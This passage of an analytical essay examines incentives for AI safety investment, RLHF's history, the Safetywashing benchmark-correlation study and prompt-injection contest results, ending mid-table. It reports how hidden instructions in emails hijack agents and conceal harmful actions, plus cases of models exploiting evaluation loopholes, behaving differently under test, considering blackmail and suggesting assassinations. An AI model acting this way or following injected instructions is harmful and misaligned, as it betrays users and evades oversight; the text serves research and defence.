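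| Level of safety data for each firm | Two firms | Five firms |
|---|---:|---:|
| The firm's own target, k_m | 25.0 | 20.0 |
| Best for the industry's total profit | 19.4 | 10.4 |
| Best for profits and consumers together, ignoring harm to consumers from accidents | 26.7 | 18.4 |
| Best for profits and consumers together, including that harm | 35.2 | 24.9 |

The last row assumes that accidents harm consumers as much as they cost firms, that nobody compensates the consumers, and that enough training could prevent all of this harm. Under those assumptions, five competing firms spend far more on safety than is best for their industry, but still stop about 20% short of the best level once harm to consumers is counted.

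The table also shows that adding competitors doesn't necessarily make products safer. Each firm's target falls from 25 to 20 as the number of firms rises from two to five, because each firm earns less and so gains less from cutting its costs. But a provider with more customers has more reason to invest. With enough firms as customers, it may do so much safety training that the firms do none themselves, and the total then rises with the number of firms.

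### Why the provider does too little

The provider's safety training helps all the firms at once, so it can be a cheap way to prevent accidents. But the provider decides how much training to do before it bargains over fees, and it then receives only part of what the firms save. Tsoy uses φ for the provider's share, which represents its bargaining power. If φ is 0.5, the provider and each firm divide the gains from their deal equally.

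Suppose ρ is also 0.5, the firms pay subscriptions, and they still do some of their own safety training. The provider then invests only a quarter of what would be best for all the companies together. Halving its reward cuts its investment by more than half because its data have diminishing returns. For example, 25 units are worth 5 to a firm, but 100 units are worth only 10.

Suppose five firms each have a target of 20, and collecting data costs the provider $1 a unit and the firms $4 a unit. Total spending is lowest if the provider collects 100 units and each firm collects 10. Instead, the provider collects 25 and each firm collects 15. The provider saves $75, but the firms together pay an additional $100. Their products are just as safe, so this wastes $25 but causes no additional accidents.

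The firms would pay the provider to invest more, but each negotiates alone. Charging for each unit of text the model processes makes the problem worse, because it discourages firms from using the model and leaves the provider with a smaller gain. In the same market with γ = 0.8, the provider would invest only about an eighth of the best amount.

### Standards, fines and subsidies

A regulator can set a minimum safety standard for the firms' finished products. If the firms already aim for a safety level of 20, a standard of 15 changes nothing and a standard of 30 raises safety to 30. The provider never responds by investing less. But stricter standards reduce profits, and a very strict one may lead firms not to use AI at all.

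A minimum standard for the provider may not improve safety. In the example above, requiring the provider to collect 100 units instead of 25 would save the companies $25, but they would cut their own training and the total would stay at 20. With ρ = 0.5, the regulator would have to require more than 400 units to make the products safer. A standard that strict could drive the provider out of the market.

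Larger fines for accidents increase b, which raises the firms' target. When β = 1, b has to quadruple for the target to double. Fines also reduce profits. Subsidies don't, but they use public money. A subsidy for the firms' training makes products safer as long as the firms do some training themselves. If they do none, the subsidy should go to the provider.

Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for accidents. If the law only moves existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider passes it on through higher fees, and investment in safety does not increase. New liability can increase investment, but it also makes AI less profitable, which weakens the incentive to invest. The first effect is stronger if training can prevent most of the harm.

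All these results assume perfect enforcement. That may be a reasonable simplification for a chatbot's advice on cancellations, which an inspector can test fairly easily, but it is less reasonable for dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

### What Tsoy's model leaves out

Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophes, which could cost more than a company can pay. The formula for accident costs describes frequent, fairly small errors that become rarer with more data.

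The main analysis also leaves out harm to third parties. The last row of the table above is based on an extension that adds harm to consumers, but not to people like the employees in the payroll file.

Another assumption is that AI gives firms only a modest advantage, so that no firm can use it to drive the others out of business. Tsoy acknowledges that this may not hold in fast-changing industries. If a slightly better product could win the whole market, firms might behave more like the teams in a race.

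The main analysis has only one provider. An appendix suggests that rival providers would lower fees without changing the amount of safety training, as long as firms found it costly to switch providers. But those providers compete only for contracts and don't decide whether to release a model early, the most important decision in the racing argument.

### How a weak rule can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a similar supply chain and find that a weak rule can make products less safe. Their simplest example has one provider and one downstream firm. The two companies' joint revenue equals the final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally and face no rule, the provider raises safety from 0 to 0.25, the firm raises it to 0.5, and each makes a profit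 of 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires the firm, but not the provider, to reach a safety level of at least 0.49. The provider can stop investing, because the firm will have to reach that level alone. The provider's profit rises to 0.245, while the firm's falls to about 0.005, barely enough to keep it in the market. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. It also falls to 0.49 in the paper's version, where the companies renegotiate their shares once they know the rule.

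The damage can be greater. With the same equal split, a minimum of 0.38 would reduce safety to 0.38, almost a quarter below the level without any rule. A minimum of 0.5 or more can't lower safety, because it is at least as high as the level the companies would have chosen without a rule.

Rules for both companies work much better. If the provider has to reach 0.5 and the firm has to reach 1, final safety doubles to 1 and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both companies would have liked this arrangement without the rule, but once the provider had reached 0.5, the firm would have saved money by stopping short of 1. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

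Tsoy finds no such backfiring, and attributes the difference partly to how Laufer and colleagues model costs. In Tsoy's model, every unit of safety data costs the firm the same, so the firm adds whatever is needed to reach a fixed total, regardless of how much the provider contributes. A standard below that total therefore has no effect. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, each further increase in safety costs more than the last. Without a rule, the firm adds 0.25 to whatever it receives, so the final product is less safe and less valuable if the provider invests less. A weak rule removes this reason for the provider to keep investing.

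The same difference matters to a charity deciding whether to do safety work for companies. In Tsoy's model, firms that still do some of their own training cut it by exactly as much as outsiders add. In the unregulated version of the other model, firms don't cut it at all. How much real firms would cut probably depends on the type of work. A firm can keep buying examples of bad travel advice at much the same price, but it may quickly run out of engineers who can redesign an agent's access to files.

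### Why the models disagree about competition

Competition encourages companies to do more of whatever helps them win, so a model's prediction about safety depends largely on its assumption about whether safety helps or hurts a company's chances. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, precautions lower a team's score, so competition reduces them. In Tsoy's model, safety training lowers a firm's costs without delaying its product or making it less useful, so competition encourages firms to do more of it than they would collectively prefer.

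The prizes are also very different. A team that comes second in the race gets nothing from its own system, and if enmity is high, it loses almost as much as it would in a disaster. A travel agency with the second-safest chatbot only sells slightly fewer holidays. The agency can also improve its chatbot after an accident, whereas a team that causes a disaster cannot try again.

Neither Armstrong and colleagues nor Tsoy tests their models against what AI companies spend. There is some evidence of time pressure, however. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* notes that several prominent safety researchers at AI companies resigned in 2024, citing concerns that release schedules were taking priority over safety. Because these researchers were unhappy enough to leave, their views may not be typical, but they were in a good position to know how their companies set priorities.

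A provider can face both kinds of competition at once. Suppose Alice's provider could spend $5 million on examples of prompt injection for training it has already scheduled. The purchase wouldn't delay the next model, and accountancy firms would notice if fewer files leaked, so competition gives the provider a reason to pay. Now suppose the provider could also delay the model by three months to test whether it behaves differently when nobody is watching. Customers would see little benefit, and a rival might release first. Stronger competition could therefore lead the provider to spend more money on safety and less time on testing.

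## Where safety research and capabilities research overlap

Some safety work also makes a product better, so a company loses nothing by doing it. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers developed partly as a safety technique and companies now use to make chatbots helpful. People still disagree about whether this work made AI safer or mainly sped up the development of more powerful AI.

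### How a safety technique became a product

RLHF uses a reward model, a second model trained to predict how people would rate an answer. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters can reward whatever the developer asks them to, so the same procedure can teach a model to write better summaries or to turn down dangerous requests.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions and train it to do what they judged best. Most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 considered this impractical because human judgements are expensive. OpenAI was still a non-profit when the work began, so this was separate safety work,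 at least at first.

Christiano never expected simple RLHF to be enough. People can't always tell whether an action will have good consequences, and a system that behaved well in training might later do damage too quickly for anyone to stop it. He wanted a working version so researchers could study these problems and try remedies such as debate, which builds on the same methods.

The commercial value of RLHF became clearer in late 2022. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that reviewers rated highest. For its successor, text-davinci-003, OpenAI used RLHF with a reward model, and ChatGPT followed a few days later. One commenter on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* had found the older model unimpressive in conversation and noticed a clear improvement on the day ChatGPT came out.

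This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may also have changed the training data. Another commenter gave most of the credit to ChatGPT's free and convenient interface. Christiano thought training the model on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect.

A critic cited Microsoft's Sydney chatbot as evidence that RLHF has a large commercial advantage over the next-best method. Gwern Branwen had guessed that Microsoft released Sydney without RLHF. If he was right, the critic argued, the next-best method had produced an "economically unviable" chatbot. That was too strong, since Microsoft kept the chatbot online, and nobody had confirmed the guess. Still, a company selling to the public cares about how a model behaves when people provoke it, and methods that differ modestly on ordinary tests may differ greatly under provocation.

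### Whether RLHF brought powerful AI closer

The critic mainly argued that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling chatbots and so drawn money into AI. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, the critic compared ChatGPT's effect to about $10 billion of extra investment and attributed at least half of it to RLHF. Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but he accepted it as plausible after the critic explained that AI investment, broadly defined, totaled $200–500 billion a year, which made the increase only 2–5%.

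They still disagreed about how much this had sped up AGI. Christiano guessed that AGI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT. The critic guessed 8–16 weeks, partly because the extra money would go more directly towards AGI, and partly because ChatGPT had set off a race between Microsoft and Google. If RLHF was responsible for half of that, it would account for four to eight weeks. These are all guesses, but they show that the two sides disagreed less than their argument suggested.

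Whether developing RLHF was worth losing a few weeks depends on what safety researchers gained from it. Christiano argues that they can learn more about the failures of RLHF by building it than by reasoning about it, and that people rarely take a speculative problem seriously while simpler ones remain unsolved. He also argues that holding RLHF back would have led people to underestimate what models could do, making progress slower at first but more abrupt later. A commenter replied that it would be better still if people then decided not to rush ahead.

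Another commenter argued that the safety researchers' work on RLHF either achieved nothing, because companies would have developed it anyway, or did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that doing something sooner or differently matters even if someone would have done it eventually, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is a good answer to the dilemma, but it doesn't show that the benefits were larger than the harm. If RLHF would otherwise have arrived a year later, the researchers are responsible for only a year's worth of its benefits and harms.

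Christiano concedes that his timing was poor in one respect. He expected methods such as debate to start working on fairly small language models, and underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else. He also rejects the idea that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment.

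RLHF's history gives some support to both optimists about market incentives and their critics. Once the technique worked, companies had good commercial reasons to spend far more on it than a charity could. But commercial incentives didn't lead them to start the work when most researchers thought it impractical.

### Measuring the overlap

People can argue indefinitely about whether a line of research counts as safety work. One can argue, for example, that more intelligent AI systems will be more moral because cooperation benefits them, or that they won't be, since sociopaths can be intelligent. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tries to replace such arguments with a measurement.

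They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, common sense and medical questions. They put the 12 tests on a common scale and combined them into a single number for each model:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z is a model's score on a test, measured in standard deviations above or below the average model, and w is the weight of that test. The researchers chose the weights by principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores that best captures the differences between the models. The combined score accounted for 71% of the variation in the 12 scores.

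They then ranked the models by capability score and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. With no ties, the formula for this rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on ability and 1, 3, 2, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, or 80%. A value of 100% means that the rankings are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other.

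Ren and colleagues call this the capabilities correlation, and they count anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---:|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives better answers in conversation | 78.7% |
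| GPQA | Answers hard science questions, used in research on supervising very able AI systems | 77.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows fewer stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Does less harm in text-based adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Repeats the user's preferred answer less often | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Knows less that would help to make a biological weapon | −87.5% |

Scores on about half the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied closely followed models' general ability. More able models were better at recognising what people consider wrong, which ETHICS tests, but behaved worse in the MACHIAVELLI games. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may be more likely than tests of behaviour to measure general ability, but warn against assuming this without checking.

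A small change in a safety metric can also greatly change how closely it tracks capabilities. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, adds a calibration error to a term that shrinks as the model becomes more certain and more accurate. Suppose two models are perfectly calibrated, but one is always 60% sure and the other always 90% sure. The second term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second. Lower Brier scores are better, so the more accurate model appears better calibrated even though both are perfectly calibrated. Across the chat models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for the calibration error alone.

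### Which attacks become harder

More capable models are better at resisting some attacks, but not others. AdvGLUE adds typos, replacement words and irrelevant sentences to ordinary language questions, and models' scores on it had a 65.5% correlation with their general capabilities. This is mostly because more capable models are better at answering the questions, since the correlation was 61.7% even without the attacks. The correlation was 81.5% for ANLI, a set of questions chosen to fool earlier models, and 45.8% for a newer version of AdvGLUE with stronger attacks.

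The results were very different for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Ren and colleagues found that capability had a correlation of −31.4% with resistance to jailbreaks written by people, −42.8% with resistance to those that another AI model wrote and refined, and −28.4% with resistance to strings of text found by automatic search. More capable models were therefore no harder to jailbreak, and perhaps slightly easier. With only 26 models, the two weaker correlations could well be due to chance.

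Similarly, image models that were better at classifying ordinary photographs were also better at classifying naturally confusing ones (a correlation of 97.9%), but not images that an attacker had altered with tiny, carefully calculated changes (−41.8%). Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on fixed collections of hard examples are more likely to rise with a model's general ability than scores on attacks that search for its weaknesses.

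None of these tests includes a prompt injection like Bob's email to Alice, so public competitions to hijack AI agents are better evidence about that kind of attack. The results do show that "robustness" is too broad a term for deciding what to fund. Companies will probably make models better at handling typos just by making them more capable, but they may need to work on jailbreaks specifically.

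### Newer models

The models in *Safetywashing* date from 2024 or earlier. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable results. Rankings on ethics and bias benchmarks agreed more with rankings on ability tests than with one another, which supports the earlier paper. The overall findings held when the researchers separated models released before and after October 2024. Scores on privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated strongly but negatively with ability.

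Part of the problem is how researchers write the questions. In BBQ, a test of social bias, a model might be told that Maria and John often go to the gym and asked which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there is no way to know. A model that answers "John" may be biased, but it may also just reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other tests of bias. Yet BBQ is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model.

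*PropensityBench* (2025) tests more directly whether models tend to behave dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity. It found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety and their general ability, which it measured by a popular ranking based on users' votes.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents, mostly using models released in 2024 and 2025. Models that scored higher on two knowledge tests also tended to do better at retail customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60). But they tended to behave worse in fictional scenarios that gave them a chance to blackmail someone or leak information (−0.44). This second correlation shrank to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the sample from 21 to 40 models. In a similar expansion, the correlation between knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34. Both changes could be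 due to chance, so it is unclear whether newer models differ from older ones.

Models with similar knowledge scores could also differ greatly in safety, depending on which company made them. Within a single company, the correlation between knowledge and safety averaged close to zero. This suggests that developers' choices have an important influence on safety, although the study can't establish which choices matter or why companies made them.

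In an early result from the same study, which covered seven models, those better at recognising harmless behaviour seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 among 18 models. Because small samples can be this misleading, there is also reason for some caution about the exact figures in *Safetywashing*, though the gap between 81% for TruthfulQA and −67% for sycophancy is too large to dismiss.

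The benchmarks that don't track ability measure different things rather than a single quality called "safety." *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused data from Ren and colleagues and found that many of these benchmarks had little correlation with one another, apart from three jailbreak tests. So a company that makes its model less sycophantic can't assume it will also be harder to jailbreak.

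### Free progress and false credit

If a safety property improves with capability, companies may supply it without meaning to. Customers pay for more capable models, and those models also repeat fewer misconceptions. A charity that spends three years improving scores on TruthfulQA might achieve less than the next ordinary model release. This supports the optimists' conclusion that some separate safety work is unnecessary, but for a different reason than they usually give, since the improvement doesn't depend on customers caring about safety.

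Ren and colleagues base their advice to researchers on the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods that exploit growing computing power tend to overtake clever improvements to fixed-size systems. They want safety researchers to focus on problems that will remain, or get worse, as models grow. Sycophancy and weapons knowledge are obvious candidates, based on their figures. Users may like flattery, and if so, neither greater ability nor customer demand would remove it.

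A company can also present ordinary progress as safety work, a practice called safetywashing. Suppose a provider trains a larger model that scores 60% on TruthfulQA, up from 50% for its previous model, and announces that it has made its AI safer. The new model does repeat fewer misconceptions, but the provider may not have done any safety research. Buyers can't tell from the announcement whether the provider has also worked on the safety problems that making models larger doesn't solve.

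This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Researchers may describe their work as safety research because a safety team did it, or because they want a grant from a safety funder. Ren and colleagues also found that warnings from a benchmark's creators do little to prevent misuse. BBQ includes unambiguous questions meant only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, yet Google DeepMind reported results on them as a measure of safety. Those results had a capabilities correlation of 76.8%.

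A model can score well on some safety tests without being safe or capable. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if AI agents' recorded actions are unsafe. Wang and colleagues calculated that a model that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1 on the test's main measure, higher than five of the 21 real models they tested. A model can also do well on tests of refusal by refusing too much. Desai and colleagues found that models better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones. Customers would soon notice these unnecessary refusals, and many would dislike them.

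Better scores on safety benchmarks may also hide a rise in total risk. In *Safetywashing*, the models that scored higher on tests of ethical knowledge also scored higher on tests of knowledge about biological weapons. A customer who wants help with accounting benefits from a more capable model and has little reason to ask what a terrorist could learn from it.

### Why a high correlation doesn't condemn a method

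A capabilities correlation compares different models, but a researcher with a new safety technique usually wants to know how it changes one model. Suppose five models, ordered from least to most able, score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 on a test of truthfulness. A new technique adds 10 points to each score without changing the models' general ability. The correlation is 100% both before and after, even though all five models have become more truthful, so it would be wrong to conclude from the correlation that the technique is useless.

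Researchers can separate a safety technique's effect from the model's general capability by testing the same model with and without the technique. In such a comparison, even the Brier score may be a reasonable measure of calibration. Ren and colleagues accept this, but doubt that researchers and companies will stick to such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular, because using a more capable model is an easy way to get a better score. Image recognition researchers earlier proposed robustness measures that controlled for capability, but later work moved away from them.

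A correlation also doesn't explain why more capable models do better. Companies with more money can afford both larger models and more safety training, so some of the improvement might disappear if they stopped the safety training. Results from base models, which haven't yet been trained to be chatbots, partly address this concern. Among base models, the capabilities correlation was still 69.7% for TruthfulQA and 64.2% for MT-Bench.

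A successful safety technique may increase the correlation. If every company adopts a defence that works better on larger models, resistance to attack will start to rise with ability. Ren and colleagues would count this as a success, because researchers could move on to another problem. RLHF may have had this effect on some tests of helpfulness, so a high correlation today doesn't show that the original research was unnecessary.

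A correlation between capability and safety scores does not show whether a model is safe enough, or when it will be. If more capable assistants leak files in 2% of attacks and weaker ones in 20%, capability has helped a great deal, but a company may still not want to connect even a more capable assistant to its payroll. A low correlation does not show that a safety test is good either, since a test that assigned scores at random would usually have one.

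### Four ways alignment funding can backfire

A funder who finds a neglected problem can still do harm by solving part of it. Guest and colleagues describe four ways this might happen.

Guest and colleagues describe a "relative progress problem", in which alignment work may speed up dangerous capabilities more than it improves safeguards. If alignment work makes a model more useful, that model earns money for training the next one and may help engineers build it. Safety research can also produce ideas for making models more capable. For example, work on understanding how models work internally inspired a method for handling longer texts. Guest and colleagues doubt that such accidental discoveries have much effect overall, because so many people are already trying to improve capabilities directly.

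Alignment work may also create a false sense of security. In one experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object placed its hand between the object and the camera, so the people judging it thought it had succeeded. RLHF is vulnerable to this kind of mistake because it rewards what looks good to raters. A technique may also work well on current models but fail on more capable ones. For this reason, Guest and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's failure to train Sydney properly may have been good for the world, since it drew attention to alignment problems without doing much harm.

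In the bad principal problem, alignment makes an AI system more obedient to someone who wants to misuse it. A totalitarian government could use a reliable system for mass surveillance more easily than one that ignored its instructions. Training a model only to be helpful can create a similar danger with ordinary users. An early version of GPT-4 had been trained with RLHF to be helpful but not yet to be harmless. When a tester posed as an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. OpenAI fixed this before release, but the example shows that RLHF makes a model safer only if the raters reward safe behaviour.

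The fourth, the dangerous valley problem, follows from the gap between a company's losses and everyone else's. Suppose releasing a system would earn its developer $1 billion and benefit its customers by another $2 billion. A disaster would cost society $500 billion, of which the developer would bear $20 billion. The developer gains from releasing the system if the chance of disaster is below 5% (1/20), but society gains only if that chance is below 0.6% (3/500).

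| Chance of disaster | Developer's expected gain from release | Society's expected gain from release | What the developer does |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 10% | −$1 billion | −$47 billion | Holds the system back |
| 2% | $0.6 billion | −$7 billion | Releases it |
| 0.1% | $0.98 billion | $2.5 billion | Releases it |

If a charity paid to reduce the risk from 10% to 2%, the developer would release the system and society would be $7 billion worse off. Reducing the risk to 0.1% would make the release worthwhile. Guest and colleagues propose licences that would let a regulator block releases in the valley, though the regulator would have to judge the risk reasonably well. The problem also arises only if the developer would otherwise hold the system back. If it would release the system even at a 10% risk, the charity's work would reduce society's expected loss by $40 billion.

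Guest and colleagues don't think these problems make alignment a bad cause, and they expect that funders can avoid or reduce them enough for the work to be very beneficial. They recommend asking applicants to explain why a project would reduce risk in particular, and having outside experts look for flaws in the explanation. The experts won't always agree. Guest and colleagues list several kinds of research that they think reduce risk more than they increase usefulness, and their paper's reviewers sometimes disagreed with the choices.

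## What customer demand has done for resistance to prompt injection

Prompt injection is the fairest test of the view that safe products sell, because paying customers are among the first to suffer from it. Providers also want to sell agents that read email, browse the web and write code with little supervision, and such agents are hard to sell if any stranger can take them over.

Customer demand has probably helped. The best models now resist prompt injection far better than any model did in early 2025. But none is immune, some companies' models fail many times as often as others', and much of the evidence comes from contests that government institutes helped to run.

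### Why models obey strangers

Typing "delete the files" into a spreadsheet cell doesn't delete any files, because the program keeps its commands separate from the data it processes. But a language model reads its instructions and other people's messages in a single prompt. Developers can mark who wrote each part of the prompt and train the model to take the marks into account. This makes the model less likely to follow instructions in those messages, but doesn't guarantee that it won't.

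Developers also cannot simply train the model to ignore every instruction in an email. If a client writes "please send the invoice to our new office", Alice may well want her assistant to do it. The assistant has to judge which requests she would approve of, and an attacker needs to fool it only once.

OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never go away completely, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The admission is credible because OpenAI sells agents and would gain from saying the opposite. Superalign reports a similar warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which doubts that developers can ever fully solve the problem inside the model.

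Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, thinks that prompt injection can't be prevented in the general case, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks. A reader replied that the research behind the impossibility claim was about jailbreaks, and that a differently designed model might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. That may be right, but it doesn't help customers choosing among today's models.

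### The 2025 competition

In March 2025 Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, invited the public to attack AI agents for prizes totalling $171,800. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts over four weeks. They targeted 22 leading models in 44 simulated settings, including one where the attacker tried to make a medical assistant reveal another patient's records. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

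Participants could message the agent directly or, like Bob, hide instructions in material that it would read. Hidden instructions succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct messages. Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including two that had not taken part. Most of the models failed in nearly every setting within 10 to 100 attempts.

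More capable models were only slightly more robust, if at all. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on tests of ability, but it wasn't proportionately harder to hijack. Newer models were little more robust than older ones. The benchmark studies described earlier found much the same for jailbreaks. Robustness to attack therefore doesn't seem to increase automatically with ability, so a provider whose models become much more robust has probably worked on robustness specifically.

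### The 2026 competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a later Gray Swan contest. In it, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, while Gemini failed at least once in all 37.

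In this contest, attackers usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final answer. In one scenario, an email assistant marked a message about an important contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary. The user saw only a normal list of urgent emails. Besides breaching security, such attacks also weaken customer demand for it, because customers who never notice an attack can't complain about it or switch providers in response.

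A model's ability again explained little of its resistance to attack. Models that scored higher on a difficult science test tended to have somewhat lower attack success rates (a correlation of −0.31), but with so few models this could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, yet attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training matter more than its ability.

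Dividing successes by attempts gives similar rates for the two contests, about 3.4% for 2025 and 3.2% for 2026, but this is not evidence that providers made no progress, because the contests measured different things. The first mixed direct messages with hidden instructions, while the second used only hidden instructions, which had worked much better in 2025. The second also required concealment, which made success harder, and tested different models in different scenarios. The published rates can't be compared directly either, because Zou and colleagues counted successes per user session and Dziemian and colleagues counted them per attempt.

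The rates also don't measure how often real attacks succeed. Participants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew which action they had to trigger, whereas Bob would have to guess how Alice's assistant works. Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on what a single malicious message can achieve.

### What happens when attackers keep trying

A success rate of 0.5% sounds reassuring until someone tries a hundred times. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and n is the number of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others, then

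chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt against Opus 4.5 independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. An attacker would need 139 attempts for a better than even chance against Opus 4.5, but only eight against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Real attempts aren't independent. If a message fails because the assistant can't open the payroll folder, sending it again won't help. Suppose an attack works 5% of the time in one office out of ten and never in the other nine. The average rate is still 0.5%, but 100 attempts are almost certain to succeed at least once in the vulnerable office and will always fail in the others, so the chance of success in a randomly chosen office is now only about 10%.

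Published tests show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for Opus 4.5 against a set of very strong attacks. VentureBeat reports similar results for its successor, Opus 4.6, when it operated a computer through the screen without extra safeguards. The table compares these results with those expected if attempts were independent.

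| Model | Success of one attempt | Number of attempts | Chance of a success if independent | Measured chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

An even clearer case comes from the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's July 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios. Only 0.54% of the attempts succeeded, or about 15 out of 2,800, and all the successes were in one scenario. If every attempt had been independent and equally likely to succeed, about nine scenarios would have had at least one success.

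Other kinds of dependence help the attacker. Attackers learn from failed attempts, and an attack that works on one model may work on another. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models. But repeated attempts also give a defender more chances to notice the attacker.

An attacker who doesn't care which company they hit can send one message to each of 10,000 firms. At a success rate of 0.5%, the attacker can expect 50 successes. The real number would probably be lower, because the attacker would know much less about each firm than the contestants knew about their targets. But a success rate that looks acceptable to one buyer can still produce a steady supply of victims across many firms.

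### Newer models

Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several developers have since built a benchmark from a later round of the competition. In its 28 new scenarios, the attacker tries to cause irreversible harm such as data theft or an unintended payment. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 reports how often an attacker would succeed at least once in 15 attempts, using 1,130 attacks from the first quarter of 2026.

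| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Anthropic has an obvious interest in publishing this table. But it tested its own models without extra safeguards, and tested its rivals' models through their public services, which may have included extra safeguards. This difference didn't favour Anthropic.

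OpenAI narrowed the gap in September with GPT-6 Astra, which it had trained against an automated attacker that searched for the model's weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures come from a larger set of 1,810 attacks, which includes some from April. Sol's rate was 20.0% on the earlier set, so Astra's 8.5% isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%.

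Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The card also warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

Testing a model against a fixed set of attacks can make it look safer than it is, because developers can prepare for attacks they have already seen. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers have beaten defences with a reported attack success rate of 0% by adapting to them. Anthropic therefore also tested Opus 5 against an automated attacker that improves with practice, and against browser attacks by professional testers. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models used extended reasoning.

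| Task | Opus 4.8 without safeguards | Opus 5 without safeguards | Opus 5 with safeguards |
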